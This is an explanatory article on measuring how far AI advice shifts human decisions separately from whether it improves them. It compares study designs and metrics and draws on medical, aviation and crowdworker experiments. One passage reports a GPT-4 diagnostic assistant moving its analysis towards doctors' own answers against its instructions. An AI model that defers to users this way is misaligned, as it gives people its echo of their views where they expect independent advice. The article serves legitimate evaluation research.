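# Measuring how much an AI shifts human decisions separately from whether it improves them

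## Influence and improvement as two separate quantities

An AI adviser gives a person a recommendation, an estimate or an argument and leaves the decision to them. Examples include programs that classify scans for radiologists and chatbots that people ask whether a headache needs a doctor. An evaluation can measure how much an adviser changes people's decisions and whether it improves them. An adviser can change decisions without improving them, and many common measures capture only one of these effects or neither.

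Influence and improvement can differ greatly. In a hypothetical example, a person answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets six right. She then sees an AI's answer to each question and may revise her own.

| Questions | Her first answer | The AI's answer | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | right |
| 5–6 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7–8 | wrong | right | right |
| 9–10 | wrong | right | wrong |

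The advice changes four answers. It mends two and spoils two, so she finishes with six right, exactly as she started.

Her *initial decision* is the one she makes before seeing the advice, and her *final decision* is the one she makes afterwards. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of both her and the AI. A *helpful change* takes a decision from wrong to right, and a *harmful change* takes it from right to wrong. If a question has more than two options, a change from one wrong answer to another is neither helpful nor harmful. *Influence* is how much the AI changes what people decide, for better or worse, compared with what they would have decided without it, here 40%. *Accuracy gain* is the share of decisions that are correct with the AI minus the share correct without it, here 60% minus 60%, or zero.

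Influence counts helpful and harmful changes together, while accuracy gain subtracts the harmful changes from the helpful ones. The gain can therefore be zero whether the AI changes no decisions or changes half of them, with as many made worse as made better. But accuracy cannot rise by ten percentage points unless at least a tenth of the decisions change.

### What the usual figures miss

Developers most often publish the AI's own accuracy. In the invented example, the AI answered eight of ten questions correctly, but its user scored only six because she followed both of its wrong answers and ignored two of its correct ones.

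*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three language models working alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who could search the web or use whatever they normally would. The transcripts show that users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then did not reliably include the right suggestion in their final answer.

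Those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and other trials have found the opposite. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. How an interface presents the advice also affects accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used a model with a fixed accuracy of 60% on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People scored 47.0% when they saw the model's answer with its predicted probabilities and 72.5% when they saw it with an explanation written by a language model.

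*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this more directly by having people answer 396 questions from a standard AI benchmark with a chatbot's help. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and how much it improved users' answers was only about 0.26. GPT-4o beat the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but its lead shrank to between five and nine points when people answered with the models' help.

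The rate at which people agree with the AI includes those who already held the same view, so it doesn't isolate influence, although it looks closer to it. The person in the example ended up agreeing with the AI on eight questions, but on four of them she had chosen the same answer before seeing the AI's. Two perfectly accurate observers will always agree, as *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) notes, even if they have never spoken.

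Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues make this their main objection to agreement measures in *Under what influence*, and their medical data support it. In one study, 12 radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays with a system that was right 78% of the time. Final decisions matched the AI's in 71% of the MRI cases and 72% of the X-ray cases, so the two systems look nearly the same on accuracy and agreement. But the radiologists changed 6% of their decisions, while the orthopaedists changed 24%. These changes, helpful and harmful together, raised accuracy by roughly one percentage point in the MRI study and nine in the X-ray study. The X-ray figures are rough because they come from seven doctors and twelve images.

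The remaining option is to ask users whether the AI helped. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid that was usually right. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate also made more errors when it failed. The correlation was 0.44 for events they missed and 0.59 for wrong instructions they followed. The experiment had only 39 students. The correlations also cover only the aid's failures, so students with the stronger belief may have gained more than the others when it worked.

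Other evidence on users' reports is mixed. Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude in their review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate. In the LSAT experiment, however, users' ratings matched their performance. Satisfaction sometimes tracks improvement, but an evaluator cannot tell when it does without also measuring improvement.

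### Three research traditions

Psychologists studied advice well before chatbots existed. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system. In its most common form, a "judge" estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, sees an "advisor's" estimate and may then revise. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from such experiments, covering 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. No other feature they tested, of the people or the task, independently predicted how far judges moved overall.

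The design measures influence well because it records a decision before and after the advice. On its own, it does not show whether the change was wise, so many researchers add a benchmark. It also leaves out much of how people take advice in ordinary life. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical experiment in which the advisor is anonymous, the judge gets the advice without asking for it, and the interaction is over in minutes. Researchers now use the same design to study AI advice. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compares advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two.

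Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice over one's own correct judgement or the available evidence, began with studies of cockpits and control rooms. Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a machine's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In the flight experiment, the aid failed to flag six events out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students knew that their instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not. On average, students with the aid still missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

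These experiments clearly show what happens when the machine is wrong, but a count of those errors leaves out what happens when it is right. Here the aid created a new kind of error but still raised the total score. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Research in this tradition tends to emphasize the errors. For example, the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which covers a similar flight task, reports that people without an aid outperformed those with one at monitoring.

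Persuasion research measures how attitudes change after a message, often on political questions. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) applies this approach to an unfamiliar topic. Its 407 participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, saw experts recommend setting money aside for the barrier's risks, and decided whether to approve that budget. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The researchers treated shifts in confidence as persuasion and changed decisions as reliance.

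A warm tone and explanations tailored to the participant's job and hobbies each made the assistant less persuasive than a plain version, but neither detectably altered how many people changed their decision. With every version, most of those who had approved the budget later rejected it. Persuasion methods suit questions like this one, where nobody can say which answer is correct, and for the same reason they usually don't measure accuracy. A study that measures only attitudes can also miss what people then do.

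### Influence, trust, reliance and persuasion

Researchers do not use "trust" and "reliance" consistently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that the concepts were still fragmented, with some work treating appropriate trust and appropriate reliance as the same thing. Most researchers now agree, however, that trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and that reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice.

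Trust and reliance do not always go together. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, largely because it was socially easier to turn to. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on a system simply to save time or effort. Trust still predicted reliance in the flood-barrier experiment, although participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less and relied on it more.

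Reliance also differs from influence. A doctor who would have diagnosed a fracture anyway, and whose AI also reports one, has acted in line with the advice but was not influenced by it. People can also change a decision to disagree with the AI. In the X-ray study, orthopaedists changed 24% of their decisions but moved into agreement with the AI in only 19% of cases. In the remaining 5% or so, they first agreed with the AI and then switched to disagreeing.

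Definitions of persuasion differ on whether it requires intention. Campagner and colleagues quote the maxim that "persuasion requires intentionality" and reserve the word for systems whose designers set out to change minds. Yazan and colleagues apply it to any change of attitude that follows a communication. The narrower definition is more useful for measurement, because "influence" can then cover every effect on decisions, intended or not, and what the system or its makers intended can be left open until there is separate evidence. Campagner and colleagues also count a shift in confidence as influence. Counting only changed decisions is stricter and will miss some real effects, but it measures influence and accuracy gain in the same unit.

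### What to record

Fully measuring both influence and improvement requires four pieces of data for each case: the initial decision, the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) collected the first three by having participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction, see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predict again. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a similar sequence.

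Without a record of the advice, an evaluator can still calculate influence and accuracy gain but cannot tell whether people moved towards the AI or away from it. Without the correct answer, the evaluator can calculate only influence. This is the case for the flood barrier, and for the life choices and ethical judgements that Ibrahim and colleagues point to, where no benchmark exists.

The initial decision is the easiest record for evaluators to leave out, because they can measure an accuracy gain without it by comparing two groups. Bean and colleagues compared groups this way, and nobody in their trial gave an answer before talking to a model. People with and without a model did about equally well at choosing what to do next, with 43% correct overall. This result could occur if the models had changed hardly any decisions, or if they had changed many, half of them for the worse.

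Even a recorded initial decision only approximates what the person would have decided without the AI. People can change their minds when they look at a question again, even without advice, and committing to an answer first may change how they treat advice. Chang and colleagues suspected this and had some participants answer alone before using the chatbot, while others used it from the start.

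## Finding out what a person would have decided without the AI

Influence and accuracy gain both compare a decision made with the AI to the decision the same person would have made without it. Only one of these decisions happens, because a person can see a case for the first time only once. Researchers call the missing decision the *counterfactual*. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. To calculate it, an evaluator must know what the person's own recommendation would have been.

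Four study designs provide a substitute for knowing what a person would have decided without the AI. An evaluator can ask for an answer before showing the advice, withhold the advice at random, randomise which option the advice favours, or have the same people work with and without the AI.

### Asking before and after the advice

The before-and-after design treats a person's initial decision, made before seeing the AI's advice, as the one they would have made without the AI. It shows how each decision changed, so the evaluator can count helpful and harmful changes. It also needs no separate control group, since each person serves as their own comparison. Raees and Papangelis point out that experiments showing the advice from the start cannot measure whether a person changed their decision.

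The design assumes that a person's first answer is the one they would have settled on without the AI. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, give a reason to doubt this. They randomly assigned doctors to diagnose kidney cases alone or to give a first answer, see GPT-5's suggestions and answer again. Doctors in the AI group had the right diagnosis among their top three in 25.4% of cases before the suggestions and 57.5% afterwards, a gain of 32 percentage points. Doctors without the AI scored 37.2%, so the gain measured against them is only 20 points. Doctors who knew that suggestions were coming may have put less effort into their first answers. Chance may also explain some of the gap between the two estimates, because the groups had only 53 and 44 members.

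### Advice at once or after a first answer

The before-and-after design will also understate the AI's influence if people become anchored to their first answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) raises this risk and distinguishes this sequential design from a concurrent one, in which people see the task and the advice together. Most real tools are concurrent, so an experiment in which people must answer first may test an interaction that users never have.

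Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's advice at once, while eight had to give provisional answers first. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely.

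Radiologists who saw the advice at once reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The difference was clearest around the 60% threshold, where findings just either side of it should be nearly alike except for the triangle. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of radiologists reporting a finding by an estimated 24 percentage points when they saw the advice at once and 11 points when they answered first. Accuracy hardly differed, at 91% and 90%.

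The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, including 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. A rough calculation shows how much influence a before-and-after design could miss here. The AI flagged a finding in about 1,160 (11%) of this group's judgements. The radiologists added 47 of these flagged findings when they revised, which raised the share they reported from about 61% to 65%. If the other group would also have reported 61% unaided, seeing the advice at once moved them by ten points instead of four. Both figures are uncertain because the study had so few radiologists.

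In most newer experiments, whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice affects its influence more than their overall accuracy. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had student teachers choose a teaching plan and a rationale for 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error. Students who answered first copied the misleading advice in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw it immediately. When the advice was good, the two groups gave the experts' answer about equally often (65% and 66%). Because of results like these, some designers propose asking users for a first answer to reduce overreliance.

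In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between seeing the AI's advice immediately and seeing it only after giving a first answer that contradicted it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US doctors worked through diagnostic cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it after making their own assessment scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who consulted it first scored about nine points higher.

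That trial also exposed a problem specific to chatbots. Doctors in the answer-first group pasted their own answers into the conversation, and the AI's analysis seemed to move towards them, although it was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view. A first answer can therefore influence the AI's advice as well as the person's decision. An evaluator can prevent this by generating the advice beforehand or keeping the first answer out of the conversation.

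### Correcting for changes people would make anyway

People who answer a question a second time may notice a word they missed, correct a slip or change their mind on a close call. A before-and-after design counts the resulting changes in their answers as the AI's influence unless a second group also answers twice without seeing any advice. Yan included such a group, whose members answered, read a prompt inviting them to reread the scenario and keep or revise their judgement, and answered again.

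Suppose that 20% of answers change in the group that sees advice and 6% change in the group that does not. The correction is a subtraction:

20% − 6% = 14 percentage points

With 200 people in each group, each answering one question, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 20 points.

The corrected figure of 14 points is the increase in the rate of change, which is the minimum share of decisions that the AI altered. The actual share could be higher because advice can also stop a change, by confirming an answer that the person would otherwise have abandoned. If everyone who would have revised anyway made the same revision after seeing the advice, the AI altered 14% of decisions. At the other extreme, if the advice persuaded all of those people to keep their first answers and caused a different 20% to change, the AI altered 26%.

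Accuracy needs the same correction. If it rises from 60% to 68% with advice, and from 60% to 62% when people only reread the question, the advice accounts for six of the eight points gained.

The groups being compared should go through identical steps apart from the advice. In Yan's experiment, the group without AI saw a prompt to reread, but the students who answered before seeing advice did not. Yan therefore treats the comparison between them as context rather than a clean estimate of the AI's effect.

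### Withholding the advice at random

An evaluator can avoid asking people for a first answer by randomly withholding advice from some people or cases. Comparing results with and without advice gives the average accuracy gain, with the tool working exactly as it normally does. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops a method based on randomising which cases get the AI's recommendation, which is feasible even where the law requires a human to make the final decision. In a live system, the cases or users without advice are called a *holdout*.

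This design assumes that the comparison group has no access to the advice and that advice on one case does not affect decisions on others. When the evaluator randomises by person, it also needs more participants than a before-and-after design, because differences between people add noise. Some people must also go without help that might have benefited them.

The main limitation is that it shows only the net change, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Pooling questions makes this worse. Suppose the AI recommends yes on one question and raises the share answering yes from 40% to 60%, and recommends no on another and lowers the share from 60% to 40%. The pooled share is 50% with or without advice, although the AI moved answers by 20 points on each question. An evaluator should therefore calculate the size of the shift for each question before averaging.

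Researchers can also generate advice for the comparison group but keep it hidden, to see how often people would have agreed with it without seeing it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did this with 13 family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Much of the agreement with bad advice would probably have happened anyway, since a wrong diagnosis suggested by the AI can also seem plausible to a doctor. The 17-point difference suggests that seeing the advice influenced the doctors, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

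### Randomising which option the advice favours

An evaluator can also give everyone advice and randomize which option it supports. For a question with options A and B, the evaluator takes the share of people who choose A when the advice supports A and subtracts the share who choose A when it supports B.

Yan's materials allow a calculation close to this, because the test had two versions that swapped which scenarios came with good advice and which with misleading advice. Among students who saw the advice at once, 66% gave the experts' answer when the AI recommended it and 37% when the AI recommended a mistake, a difference of 29 percentage points. Among those who first answered without the advice, the difference was 12 points. Yan assigned the versions by participant number instead of a separate random draw, so the comparisons are not strictly randomised.

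The design needs no first answer, no group without advice and no ground truth, so researchers can use it even when expert analysts are judging questions that have no agreed answer. But they must write equally convincing advice for both sides, or the result will partly reflect how well each side was written. If one side is wrong, they must also be willing to mislead some participants.

Comparing good advice with misleading advice cannot show what people would have decided with no advice, so the comparison alone cannot measure an accuracy gain. The 29-point difference could come from good advice helping, misleading advice harming, or both. Yan's results suggest both, because students who saw misleading advice immediately did worse than the group without AI, and students who saw good advice did better.

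### Comparing the same people with and without the AI

In a crossover design, each person works on some cases with the AI and on others without it. This removes most of the noise from differences in skill, so a smaller sample will do. The evaluator must vary which condition comes first, or practice and fatigue will look like effects of the AI. The cases in the two conditions must also be comparable.

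Kokje and colleagues used different cases for each condition. Each of the 86 participants judged 40 pairs of faces without advice, 40 with immediate advice, and 40 where advice appeared only if it contradicted their first answer. They varied the order of the conditions and rotated the pairs, so that each pair appeared in every condition across the sample but no participant judged the same pair twice. People did better with either form of advice than with none.

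Other experiments repeat the same cases after a break long enough for people to forget them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), students classified 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI, 28 days apart, and half of them started with the AI. A long break gives participants time to drop out, and 17 of the 68 students missed the second session. If the students who drop out differ from those who stay, the result may not apply to the whole group.

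In the AI session, Baltay and colleagues also recorded each student's first answer before showing the advice, so they could compare it with the same student's answers in the session without AI. A difference would suggest that the AI session's extra steps, such as listing features of the X-ray before answering, had changed the students' unaided judgement.

When people see the AI only on a second look at a case, its effect is mixed with the effect of looking twice, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the two. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data from 227 radiologists who had taken part in one of three versions of an experiment. In one version, 35 radiologists reviewed 50 cases and then reviewed the same cases again with AI. Martin notes that comparing these two reviews combines both effects.

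### Carry-over and outside help

Advice on one case can affect decisions on later ones. People may learn from the AI, come to distrust it, or put in less effort because they expect help. If the evaluator randomises by case, the cases without advice show how people accustomed to the AI decide when it is briefly absent, which may differ from how they would have decided had they never used it. Randomising by person avoids this problem but requires a larger sample.

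Researchers can also test for carry-over. Baltay and colleagues found no statistical sign of it, although a test with 51 students could easily miss a moderate effect. Yan had all three groups answer new questions without AI about two weeks later. Students who had answered before seeing the AI's advice scored 47%, compared with 41% for those who had seen the advice immediately and 45% for those who had never had the AI. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

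People in the comparison group may also consult an AI elsewhere. In the kidney trial, 61% of the doctors assigned to work without AI normally used language models at least once a month. If a quarter of a comparison group gets equivalent advice from another source, a true effect of 14 points will be measured as 10.5. Cusacovich and colleagues told their doctors not to use outside aids, and recruited at most one per clinic so that participants could not influence each other.

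Other tools should be allowed, though, if the aim is to learn what a new tool adds to the help people already have. In the trial of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues, for example, the comparison group used whatever it normally would. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately varies outside help. Participants make and revise forecasts with advice from an employer's AI, a personal AI, both or a human expert. In some rounds, they must enter a code before time runs out to see the personal AI's advice, which separates the decision to seek advice from getting it.

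### Average influence and influence on one person

An average effect can hide large differences between people. In Martin's data, radiologists were 90.1% accurate on average without AI and 90.6% with it, but the gain had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points across pairings of radiologist and patient. Much of that spread is probably noise, because each case involved 15 judgements and one different answer could move its score by almost seven points. For most of the radiologists, the comparison also used different patients with and without AI.

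To measure influence on a particular person, an evaluator can randomly withhold advice on some of that person's cases. This takes many cases. For someone who gets about half of the answers right, the accuracy gain estimated from 100 cases with advice and 100 without has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

No design can show with certainty that the AI caused a particular change. In the earlier example, 20% of answers changed with advice and 6% changed without it, so the advice caused at least 70% of the changes in the group that received it. The evaluator still cannot tell which ones.

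| Purpose | Most suitable design | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count helpful and harmful changes case by case | Ask before and after advice, with a second group answering twice without it | The first answer anchors people or is less careful than usual |
| Measure the accuracy gain from a tool as people normally use it | Withhold advice from randomly chosen people or cases | The comparison group gets help elsewhere |
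| Measure influence when there is no agreed answer or everyone must receive advice | Randomise which option the advice favours | One side's advice is more convincing, and there is no unaided baseline |
| Measure an average effect with few participants | Have the same people work with and without the AI, in varied order | Experience with the AI carries over, or people drop out |
| Estimate influence on one person | Randomly withhold advice across many of that person's cases | The margin of error stays wide |

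## Measuring how far advice moves a decision

After recording decisions with and without advice, an evaluator has to express the difference as a number, and the right calculation depends on the kind of decision. Someone estimating a price can move part of the way towards the AI's figure, while someone choosing between surgery and physiotherapy either changes their choice or keeps it.

### Numerical answers

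For estimates, the standard measure is the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a person guesses that a town has 40 pharmacies, sees an AI's estimate of 80, and settles on 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40 would give 0 and adopting the AI's figure would give 1. A final answer of 30 would give −0.25, because the person moved away from the advice.

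The signs matter because a version that uses absolute distances, which Campagner and colleagues list, gives 0.25 whether the person ends at 50 or at 30. The absolute version also counts random changes of mind as influence, while in the signed version they roughly cancel out across many answers. To correct for changes that aren't random, the evaluator still needs the second group described earlier, which answers twice without advice. The evaluator calculates that group's weights using the advice its members would have seen, and subtracts the average.

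The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, it can produce misleading results. A person who first answers 79, sees advice of 80 and settles on 82 moves by only three pharmacies but gets a weight of 3. Averaging this with the weight of 0.5 from the first example gives 1.75, so it would look as if people typically go far beyond the advice.

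Researchers usually deal with this by capping the size of each weight at 1, which lowers the average to 0.75. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) set the cap at 5 in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* Their participants answered by stating how sure they were, and someone who combines advice with their own knowledge can reasonably end up surer than the adviser.

Suppose a person is 70% sure that a painting is Baroque rather than Romantic, and an adviser with independent evidence is 75% sure. If both periods were equally likely to begin with, the combined odds are 70/30 × 75/25 = 7 to 1, or 87.5%. A perfect reasoner would therefore move 17.5 points when the advice was only 5 points away, a weight of 3.5. Capping the weight at 1 would make this look the same as adopting the adviser's 75%. Since the choice of cap can change the result this much, an evaluator should fix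 it before seeing the data.

Another solution is to divide the total movement towards the advice by the total distance, instead of averaging the ratios. The two pharmacy answers then give (20 + 3) / (40 + 1) = 0.56. This prevents small denominators from dominating, although it gives more weight to cases where the advice was far from the first answer. A version of this also works with a holdout, where nobody gives a first answer. If people without advice average 40, people who see advice of 80 average 60, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the advice moved the average halfway to 80.

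Weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person closes, so it can be large even when the estimate barely moves. Someone who moves from 79 to 79.5 after advice of 80 scores 0.5, but that change would rarely alter what they do. The evaluator should therefore report the average distance moved, in the original units, next to the weight.

### Whether people respond, and by how much

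An average weight on advice of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. If the AI is badly wrong, everyone ends up somewhat wrong in the first case, while in the second, half the people end up with the AI's full error.

Vodrahalli and colleagues separate these possibilities with a two-stage account. In the first stage, which they call activation, a person either responds to the advice or leaves their answer alone. In the second, integration, those who respond settle how far to move. If everyone who doesn't respond has a weight of zero, the stages combine as follows:

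average weight = share who respond × average weight among those who respond

An average of 0.4 could therefore come from 50% of people moving 80% of the way, or from 80% of people moving halfway.

The researchers recruited more than 1,100 crowdworkers across their experiments. In the main experiments, people judged 32 items of one type, such as which of two cities a photograph showed, by placing a marker on a scale from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other. They then saw advice and could move the marker. Some participants saw an icon of a person beside the advice and others saw an icon of a computer, but the researchers generated the advice in the same way for both groups and told both it was 80% accurate. They counted a move of at least 3.5% of the scale's width as a response to the advice.

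| Task | Responded to "human" advice | Responded to "AI" advice | Adviser that participants expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period of a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| City in a photograph | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 39.8% | 34.0% | Human |
| Income from census details | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |

In each task, people responded about six percentage points more often when the advice was labelled as coming from the adviser they expected to be better. Vodrahalli and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the label on how far people moved once they responded. The label may still affect this second stage, but any effect was too small for them to detect.

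They then ran a similar experiment with 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice came from a working AI model, again labelled as human or AI. The dermatologists responded to about 30% of the advice under either label. Those with more years of practice responded less often, but experience had no detectable effect on how far the advice moved them when they did respond.

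These results are a good reason to publish the whole distribution of weights, or at least the share of people who did not move, the share who adopted the advice outright, and how far everyone else typically moved. If a warning label halves the average weight, for instance, the evaluator will want to know whether fewer people are following the advice or the same number are following it more cautiously.

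### Choices between options

For a choice between two options, the weight of advice can take only two values when the person and the AI first disagree: 1 if the person switches to the AI's option and 0 if they don't. Its average is the *switch fraction*:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / cases where person and AI first disagreed

In the ten-question example at the start, the person first disagreed with the AI on six questions and switched on four of them, a switch fraction of 67%. Influence there was measured as the share of all decisions changed, which was 40%.

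Names vary between papers, so the denominator is worth checking. Campagner and colleagues also use "switch fraction" to mean switches to the AI's answer divided by all cases, which would be 40% here.

The switch fraction measures how often people adopt the AI's answer when it contradicts their own. An AI with a high switch fraction can still change few decisions overall, because its total effect also depends on how often it and its users disagree. If an AI contradicts its users in 5% of cases and they switch in 80% of those cases, it changes 4% of their decisions. If it contradicts them in half of all cases and they switch in only 30% of those, it changes 15%.

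It also leaves out some changes. A person may abandon an answer the AI agrees with, or respond to disagreement by choosing a third option. The share of all decisions changed includes both, so an evaluator should report it too.

Campagner and colleagues also object that the switch fraction has a wider margin of error because it uses only part of the data. With 100 independent decisions, 20 disagreements and 10 switches, the switch fraction is 50%, plus or minus about 22 percentage points. Switches as a share of all decisions are 10%, plus or minus about six points, which is a larger margin relative to the estimate. A better reason to report both is that the switch fraction measures how often people switch when they disagree with the advice, while the share of all decisions also depends on how often they disagree.

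### Agreement before and after the advice

Plain agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, overstates influence because it includes cases where the person already agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. In the MRI study by Campagner and colleagues, for example, radiologists were right 79% of the time before advice, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been right in 63% of cases (0.79 × 0.80) and both wrong in another 4% (0.21 × 0.20). They would therefore have agreed in 67% of cases before the advice, compared with the 71% that the researchers found after it.

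The *Influence Index* of Campagner and colleagues deals with this by comparing agreement before and after:

Influence Index = agreement of final decisions with the AI − agreement of initial decisions with the AI

Both terms are adjusted for chance. A simple adjustment subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that agreement could exceed it:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

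In the ten-question example, agreement rose from 40% to 80%. If the AI's answers, the person's first answers and her final answers each contain five yeses and five noes, chance agreement is 50%. The adjusted figure is (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.2 before the advice and (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6 afterwards, so the index is 0.8. Campagner and colleagues suggest Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for small samples and would give an index of 0.76.

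The index was zero for the MRI study and 0.27 for the X-ray study, although final agreement was almost the same in both. In the MRI study, about half of the decisions the radiologists changed moved into agreement with the AI and about half moved out of it, and the index subtracts one from the other. Some of those changes may have come from looking at the scan again, but the index would be zero even if the AI had caused them all, so a zero doesn't show that the AI had no effect.

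The adjustment for chance also makes the index hard to compare between tasks. Suppose agreement rises from 92% to 96%. If yes and no are equally common, the index is 0.08. If the person and the AI each say yes in only 5% of cases, as they might when screening for a rare disease, chance agreement is 90.5% and the same rise gives an index of 0.42. The same number of decisions moved in both cases, so an evaluator comparing two products on different tasks should also report the unadjusted change in agreement, which here is four percentage points for both.

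### Confidence and willingness to answer

Advice can also change how sure people are of an answer they keep. A doctor who goes from 60% to 85% sure of a diagnosis after the AI agrees may now skip a confirming test. To measure this, the evaluator asks for confidence before and after the advice and records the change in confidence in the AI's answer. The change counts as positive if the person's confidence in their own answer rises when the AI agrees or falls when it disagrees.

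A scale that runs from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, like the one Vodrahalli and colleagues used, records choice and confidence together. But participants who started within 3.5% of an end of the scale could not move far enough to count as responding when the advice agreed with them, so an evaluator could mistake them for people who ignore advice.

Advice can change people's confidence without changing their decision. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them. Each participant then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own prediction. Confidence was lower afterwards, and it fell more among people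 who rejected the advice, whose weight of advice would have been zero or close to it. The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the fall could have come from thinking about the prediction twice.

Soleimanof and Neufeld set the advice relative to each person's first answer, which helps measure influence because it rules out advice that nearly equals that answer. But the advice then depends on the person's answer instead of on the facts, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an adviser of a given accuracy.

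Some people would rather give no answer than a doubtful one, and advice can change that too. The measure is a subtraction:

change in willingness to answer = share of questions answered with the AI − share answered without it

If someone answers 70 of 100 questions alone and 95 with an AI, the share of questions answered rises by 25 percentage points. The evaluator should keep the blank responses in the data. If none of the 70 original answers changed, dropping the blanks would give a switch fraction of zero, even though the AI had led the person to answer 25 more questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments in which access to an AI nearly eliminated refusals to answer and almost doubled confidence.

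### Why stated attitudes are a poor substitute

Whether people say they like, trust or would choose an AI adviser is a poor guide to how much it influences their decisions. Their answers can overstate or understate its influence, though asking takes much less work than recording each decision before and after the advice.

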